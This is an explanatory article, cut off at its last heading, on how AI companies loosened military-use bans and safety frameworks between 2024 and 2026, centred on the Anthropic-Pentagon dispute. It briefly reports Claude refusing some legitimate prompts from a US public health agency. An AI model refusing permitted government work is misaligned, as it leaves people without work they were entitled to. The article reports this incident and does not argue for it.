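# How competing AI companies loosen safety and use restrictions one after another

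## What counts as one AI company following another in loosening its rules?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules about how they test those models and what customers may do with them. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its lab Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). They wrote most of these rules themselves and weakened many of them between 2024 and 2026. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications and weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

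Many of these changes came within months of one another, but timing alone can't show that each company was following the last. Companies also change similar rules at around the same time because they face the same government, customers or new law.

### Three kinds of voluntary rule

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider. It forbids weapons design, disinformation and many other uses. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend or close an account.

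Anthropic tells users that it will update its usage policy as the technology and the risks evolve. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include the line "We update as we learn", and OpenAI says it does this partly to keep the rules from being overly restrictive. Both companies can also relax a rule for a single customer without changing the public policy. Anthropic may tailor restrictions in a government contract if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners.

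A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. It usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic promises measures including filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. The first version went further by committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI.

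Companies mostly decide internally whether to change their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to look after its public mission. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though outsiders could easily get the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably.

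The law has begun to cover these documents, mainly by requiring companies to disclose revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, describes these requirements. California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company can meet both requirements while weakening a promise. Contracts bind companies more tightly. For example, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) noted that existing agreements continued to apply.

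Testing practices cover which dangers a company checks a model for, who does the checking, and how long evaluators have with the model before release, which is called the testing window. Frameworks set out part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of tests among the elements that frameworks share. Much of the rest is habit and private arrangement, so there is no published rule to compare before and after a change. Outside checks on compliance are also limited, partly because companies release little information and no standard external audit exists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

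### Sequential loosening and three things that resemble it

Sequential loosening means that several competitors drop or weaken similar restrictions one after another. Matching is a stronger claim, that a company changed a rule because a rival had changed its own. Anyone arguing for matching first has to rule out clarifications, breaches and common causes, which can all look like one company following another.

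Some edits change the wording of a rule but not the practice. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement to its framework that it remained free to pause development even where the framework did not require it, and explained that this had also been true under the previous version (Anthropic, 2026). That edit was a clarification, but companies describe larger changes in the same terms. OpenAI's changelog says its update of 10 January 2024 made the usage policies "clearer". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the two texts and found that the update had removed an explicit ban on military use. Whether the new text permits something the old one forbade is a better guide than the company's description of the change.

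Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company has loosened its rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company might tighten its internal process while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse, and that without a log of changes an observer can hardly distinguish adaptation from weakening. Such logs exist but leave a lot out. Zhu examined eight framework revisions for which the company had published some account of its changes, and found 392 material changes. For 64% of them, the company's account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% on a looser standard that gives credit for mentioning the general area. By the stricter standard, companies left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding and no human coded independently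 of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

Breaching a rule differs from loosening it because the rule itself doesn't change. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had breached the earlier version by finishing a round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The revision also loosened the rule by lengthening the interval to six months, which Anthropic justified by saying that rushed tests were worse tests. Rivals can read a rewritten rule and respond to it, but they may never hear of a breach, especially when companies judge their own performance against rules they wrote, as Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

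Several companies may change their rules at about the same time because of a common cause, such as a new government or a new buyer, and the timing can make it look as if one copied another. In August 2025 Anthropic announced revised rules on the use of its models for legal, medical and financial advice, with an emphasis on human oversight. OpenAI updated its own policy along similar lines in late October. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's briefing for clients, notes the resemblance and then describes new laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee such advice. It is unclear whether OpenAI followed Anthropic or both companies were responding to the same laws. These rules added safeguards, but the same difficulty arises when companies remove them.

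### Five tests for matching

Outsiders rarely see a company's discussions about changing a rule, so the evidence that it followed another company is mostly indirect. Five tests help to sort this evidence.

The first test is that the follower must change its rules after the leader does, and normally after the leader's change has become known. This test is the easiest to apply but also the weakest, because when several companies change a rule, one of them has to go first whether or not the others are following it. The dates also need care because a change can be announced before it takes effect. OpenAI, for example, announced its latest usage policy on 21 October 2026 and put it into effect on 20 November. If a company weakens a promise without announcing it, rivals can't react until somebody notices.

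If a company cites its rivals as a reason for loosening a rule, that is also evidence that it is following them. Some companies' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company lower its own requirements because of what rivals do. OpenAI adopted one in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

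A company that cites its rivals is not always responding to something a rival did. Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite of its framework by citing a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others pressed ahead. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Stated reasons can also mislead. A company may use competition as an excuse for a change it wanted anyway, or it may copy a rival and explain the change in terms of clarity and learning.

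Then there is competition for the same business. If two companies bid for the same contracts or court the same subscribers, a ban at one of them sends customers to the other, and the company with the ban has a reason to drop it. If they sell to different buyers, that reason mostly disappears. (They may still compete for staff or investors, so the test should cover whatever the restriction actually costs.)

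Matching is also more credible when no shared outside event explains the change equally well. A change of administration, a new statute or a large new buyer could each lead several companies to loosen their rules without any of them copying a rival. Matching is still possible in these cases, because a company may respond to a new buyer and to a rival's bid for that buyer at the same time. But the order in which the companies changed their rules is no longer evidence for one explanation over the other.

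The last test compares the first mover's competitors with unexposed companies, which face the same government, laws and news but do not compete with it. Rivalry is the likelier explanation if only the competitors loosen their rules, and a common cause is likelier if the unexposed companies loosen theirs too. Because the unexposed companies act as a control group, this test would give the best evidence of the five. It is also the hardest to apply to AI, because there are so few companies to compare. Of the twelve developers that Zhu studied, only seven had published more than one labelled version of a framework, and several of those compete directly. Companies that never had the restriction can't be used for comparison either, since they have nothing to drop.

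The order of events alone proves little about whether one company followed another. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each forbid customers to use their models to read medical scans. In January a regulator creates a licence for such software. Alder drops its ban on 10 March, Birch on 2 April and Cedar on 20 April. The sequence looks like a cascade and passes the test of order, but all three companies could have been responding to the licence.

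Birch's change does not meet the other criteria for following Alder. Birch cites the new licence in its announcement and mentions no competitor. Alder sells to hospitals and Birch to book publishers, so Birch was not losing customers to Alder. The licence is enough to explain all three changes. Cedar, which sells only to game studios and competes with neither company, also dropped its ban, as one would expect if the regulator was the cause.

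If there were no licence, Alder and Birch were bidding for the same chain of hospitals, Birch had told the chain that it would allow whatever Alder allowed, and Cedar kept its ban, the case that Birch matched Alder would be strong, even though the dates for both companies would be unchanged.

### Other terms, and the main episodes

Competition can push standards down (a race to the bottom) or up (a race to the top). A holdout is a company that keeps a restriction after its rivals have dropped theirs.

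Two terms come from the US Defense Department's dealings with AI suppliers. "All lawful uses" is a contract term the department sought that would let it use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. A supply chain risk designation is a formal US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts.

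The main episodes concerning military use and safety frameworks, in order of date:

- 10 January 2024: OpenAI deletes the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy.
- June 2024: Anthropic describes contractual exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic lengthens the interval between its comprehensive safety evaluations from three months to six.
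- 4 November 2024: Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024).
- 4 February 2025: Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes version 2 of its safety framework, with a competitor clause.
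- 14 May 2025: Anthropic widens the group of insiders against whom its security standard need not protect.
- August 2025: xAI revises its safety framework and publishes no account of the changes.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic removes its unilateral pause commitment from its safety framework.
- Late February 2026: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labels it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announces a classified-network deal hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.
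- By late August 2026: a federal judge rules for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: OpenAI's revised usage policies take effect, with an approval requirement for national security and law enforcement uses.

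## How did the bans on military and weapons uses fall in 2024 and 2025?

Google published the oldest of these bans in June 2018, after its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune described the programme's aim as helping weapons systems identify targets. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) recalled that Google left the project after a damaging internal fight. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles days later.

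The principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Unlike the entry on weapons, the entry on overall harm allowed Google to go ahead despite a material risk, but only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

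Google never banned military customers. In the same post, it promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and to look for more work of this kind. The weapons ban was also hard to apply. Fortune (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". Project Maven is a hard case because software that labels objects in drone footage injures nobody itself, but could well "directly facilitate" an injury if an operator uses the labels to pick a target.

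Employees could still use Google's AI principles to challenge the company. In September 2022, Google workers and Palestinian activists cited the principles in calling on Google to leave Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google answered that the contract covered everyday government workloads and was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified ones. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* recounts the episode and quotes Human Rights Watch, which doubted how closely Google had followed its principles but thought they helped workers push back.

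The training company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* that the pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. The Pentagon could therefore buy cloud computing and AI from large suppliers without a comparable ban.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's ban was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, the company prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept read "military and warfare" as ruling out any official use by the Defense Department or another state military. In the new text, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

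The new wording prohibits a kind of act instead of excluding a whole class of customer. An army could now use ChatGPT to write code or process procurement orders (two of The Intercept's examples) as long as it did not use the model to develop or use weapons. The new weapons ban is, if anything, slightly stricter, because it covers using weapons as well as developing them.

However, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to legality. She noted that developing weapons and waging war are lawful to various extents, so a rule based on compliance with the law could still allow a good deal of both.

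OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and later added that it wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission. OpenAI told Engadget (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*) that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this. The national security explanation is more convincing, because OpenAI could have made the page easier to read without removing the ban, but could hardly have pursued defence work openly with the ban in place.

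The Intercept found custom ChatGPT bots which suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork while OpenAI's ban on military use was in place. OpenAI employees have since disclosed that the Pentagon used the company's models during the ban, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. At the time, the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which held a licence to OpenAI's technology. To some extent, then, OpenAI was changing its rule to match what military users were already doing.

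OpenAI's public policy, in the version that took effect in November 2026, still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use". It also forbids national security uses "without our review and approval". But OpenAI can exempt specific partners from some restrictions, so the public text does not show what a particular defence customer may do.

### Exceptions and partnerships in 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic instead left its general usage policy in place and wrote exceptions into contracts with selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed those agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It announced the exceptions publicly and said it made them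 because carefully chosen agencies could put the model to beneficial uses that the general policy ruled out.

The list of prohibited uses did not show the change, because the exceptions applied only to some customers and the contracts were private. During its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic described the work in broader terms than intelligence analysis. It wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024" and had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

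Meta made a larger exception on 4 November 2024. The licence for its Llama models, which people can download and run on their own computers, forbade "military" and "warfare" uses. Meta exempted US national security agencies and their private contractors but kept the ban for everyone else. It announced the exemption publicly and named defence contractors among its partners. It argued that openly available American models would serve the security of the United States and its allies, and that it was in their interest for these models to prevail over Chinese ones.

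Anthropic had allowed selected agencies to use its models for a fairly narrow purpose, whereas Meta allowed a whole category of military users. Meta was also less able to monitor them, because a company can see requests and close accounts when it runs the model itself, but not when others run copies on their own machines. The licence was Meta's main means of control, so an exemption from it removed most of what had prevented US contractors from using the models for military work.

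Two commercial deals followed within a month, and neither involved changing a published rule. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company that sells heavily to the military, and with Amazon's cloud business. The partnership gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude through Palantir's software. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) attributes Claude's wide use inside the Defense Department to the integration with Palantir.

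On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a maker of AI-powered drones and other autonomous systems, on technology to defend against hostile drones. OpenAI's changelog has no entry between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025, so the policy wording adopted in January 2024 still applied. OpenAI said the partnership complied with its policy because the systems were defensive.

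That argument relies on a narrow reading of "weapons". A system that detects an incoming drone and helps an operator respond protects people, but it is also part of how the drone gets shot down. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, had already told The Intercept she thought the January change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not directly develop weapons, narrowly defined. She also thought it would be disingenuous to separate a weapon from its command and control systems.

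### Google removes its list

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made allowances for US defence or intelligence customers by the time Google changed its principles on 4 February 2025. Google deleted the whole list of "applications we will not pursue", including the entries on weapons and surveillance. *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) reported that Google replaced the list with a section on "responsible development and deployment", which promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

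Google kept some of its old ideas in a weaker form. In *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the change, the company said it would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. In 2018 Google had applied almost the same test to its AI work in general, but had excluded weapons without weighing benefits against risks. Under the 2025 text, it can weigh a weapons project like any other. Google also said it would consider whether a customer needed custom research or only general-purpose technology, a factor it had listed in 2018 too. Separate product policies continued to forbid illegal uses.

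Google published the new principles but did not point out what it had removed. TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance* noted that the list was still online on 30 January. The Washington Post spotted the deletion, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred to the blog post, which did not mention the old promises. Google did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it planned any limits on national security uses.

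Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the post. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. The first two reasons might explain why Google wanted to rewrite its 2018 principles, but only the national security argument explains why it would drop a ban on weapons. Hassabis and Manyika described the competition as geopolitical and named no rival company.

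Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that Google's decision to drop its ban was not at all surprising, since the company already supplied the US military with cloud services. She was struck that Google felt able to make such a public change without facing a significant backlash. A backlash among Google's own staff had led to the ban in 2018.

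The table lists the four rule changes. It omits the Palantir and Anduril deals, which the companies made without announcing new policy text.

| Date | Company | Old text | New text | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Bans using the service to "develop or use weapons" | First of the four |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | General usage policy, including a ban on designing or using weapons | Same policy, with contractual exceptions for selected government agencies | About five months |
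| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Llama licence bans "military" and "warfare" uses | Same ban, with an exemption for US national security agencies and their contractors | Four to five months |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Rules out weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned applications; promises human oversight and a weighing of benefits against risks | Three months |

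The Future of Life Institute's summary that all four companies reversed earlier bans on military applications fits OpenAI and Meta best. Google had never ruled out military work in general, and Anthropic's exceptions began with intelligence analysis. Google was the only one of the four to delete an explicit weapons ban from its public principles, and it had been the first to adopt one. The four companies made their changes within a span of just under thirteen months.

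### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department announced two-year contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Its digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. OpenAI had won its award earlier that summer, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*.

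The contract ceilings were modest by defence industry standards. Palantir and Anduril each recorded about $900 million in defence revenue in 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. But under the contracts, four competing AI developers were working for the same military buyer at the same time. CDAO also announced that it was giving staff across the department access to generative AI models inside existing military platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme that Google left in 2018.

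The companies and the Pentagon disclosed little about the terms. Anthropic said it would identify where AI could help most, build prototypes on Defense Department data and work to anticipate hostile uses of AI, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. Google said it would help the department address defence challenges and adopt AI agents at scale.

In September 2026, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of records obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, many heavily redacted. They included the original agreements and later amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to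 "warfighting". Google's examples of acceptable military work in 2018 had included recruitment and veterans' healthcare, so its position had changed considerably in seven years, though the redactions make it hard to tell whether any particular prototype would have broken the old ban.

The records also show a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale. Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon would share data with each other. The companies were also to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which meant advising the Pentagon on dangers that their own future models might pose. Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's edit in 2024, was by now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute. She saw a conflict of interest in relying on companies to report the risks of their own products and argued for independent assessment, according to the institute's *AI Giants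 Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

One disputed clause concerns how often a model should refuse military requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in an expanded version of OpenAI's contract from early 2026, which was not part of the 2025 original. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version bearing the same number on 6 February 2026. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

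The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI signed the version with the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation while the department investigated. The clause is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it does not establish what OpenAI accepted. It also suggests that a company could loosen restrictions without changing its published usage policy, by supplying a customer with a model that seldom refuses.

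The published policies are also a poor guide to these contracts because a supplier's usage policy binds the Pentagon only as far as the contract makes it binding. The July 2025 deals were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible instrument that federal agencies can use for prototypes. As Lawfare explained, the two sides negotiate the limits on use in such an agreement, subject to federal law.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic insisted on two restrictions in its July 2025 agreement, against mass domestic surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a 2026 dispute centred on those restrictions, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting that September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*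 (2026) reported that by February 2026 the other three companies had agreed to drop, for Pentagon work, the restrictions they place on ordinary users. At that point the military was using their models only on unclassified systems.

Congress had trouble finding out what limits remained. In July 2026, Senator Warren, a Democrat, complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) that the Defense Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" while it expanded its use of AI. The letter concerned newer agreements for classified networks, which the Pentagon had announced with eight companies that May. The September release included one contract covering OpenAI's classified deployment, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other contractors.

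## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses?

By January 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its rules for the military well beyond the exceptions it made in 2024. Its usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on Pentagon systems and could not see what users asked Claude to do.

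In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

### The two limits and the Pentagon's objection

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and thought that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. That objection could stop applying as models improve. It opposed mass domestic surveillance because it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would hold however well the models worked.

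Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could buy location records and shopping histories that companies sell openly. Analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person in the data. If no law forbids this, a contract that permits all lawful uses would allow it.

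The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits and that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The instruction covered all suppliers, so Anthropic faced pressure from the buyer whether or not a rival loosened its rules first.

The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Officials cited three incidents:

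- Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.
- In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with another Pentagon supplier.

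The most serious concern is that a commander might have to wait for a company's permission in the middle of a mission. The health agency's trouble shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security customers. The refusals also came from the model's own behavior, which deleting two contract clauses would not change. Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted against Anthropic that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

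### What the negotiation emails show

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, the emails became public on 30 June in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin concluded that the two men were arguing over who decides how the military uses AI.

The exchange was polite. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He warned that a model used for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses.

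Lin found no discussion in the record of Anthropic as a supply chain risk until after the dispute had reached the press. By then, Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

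The emails also show that a deal was still possible at the end. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk to national security, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the district court treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors and none had ever raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

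The two threats are inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Hegseth's remark about other vendors was a more ordinary kind of pressure. He could do without Anthropic because its competitors were willing to sign.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

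Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) noted that such a ban could affect Anthropic's access to Amazon's cloud storage and Nvidia's chips, which it relies on. Anthropic said Hegseth had no legal power to impose the ban, because a designation could apply only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contract work.

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

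Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. It was narrower than Hegseth's post, barring Anthropic from Pentagon purchases for national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Amodei noted that it did not affect contractors' unrelated work. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### OpenAI's terms compared with Anthropic's

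OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and amended the surveillance terms on 2 March. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic insisted on.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
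| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful | First version: no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with" listed laws. Amended version: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No use of current models in fully autonomous weapons, even where lawful | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
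| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | No decisions that require human approval under the same rules |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Technical control | None once Anthropic has delivered the model | Cloud only; OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards, with cleared staff involved |

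The companies named the same two dangers, but Anthropic wanted to forbid some things that the law allows, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where rules already require human control. The Pentagon writes some of those rules itself, but OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published wording partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" is undated.

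The first surveillance clause in OpenAI's deal was weak, because a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring allows monitoring with some constraints. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House. The amendment was a real improvement because it covered surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sellers, the kind that a promise to obey the law is least likely to prevent.

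The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that sceptics still thought the new wording was vague enough to allow domestic surveillance. The ban covers "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, and it begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". It would not obviously cover Amodei's case of a model that gathers more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI mainly replied that critics should look beyond the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. OpenAI can check for forbidden uses with its own classifiers, programs that flag certain requests, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It also said that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI wrote that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies,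 which was a fair criticism of Anthropic because it had no way to detect a breach of its two bans.

OpenAI's safeguards also make the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to understand. Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic could not do that to a model it had already delivered. OpenAI operates and updates the safeguards around its models, so it seems to have more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from a supplier that had agreed to "all lawful purposes", which suggests that it cared more about the contract term than the technical risk.

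There is less evidence about Google and xAI. By February, Axios had reported that both companies, like OpenAI, had agreed to lift their ordinary restrictions for Pentagon work, though at that stage only on unclassified systems. Hegseth's comment that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns is consistent with that report, although he made it while pressing Anthropic to give in. His January instruction would also apply to any later contract with either company. None of this establishes whether Google or xAI obtained written limits like OpenAI's. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but that request doesn't show that any company accepted them.

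### Why two courts reached opposite results

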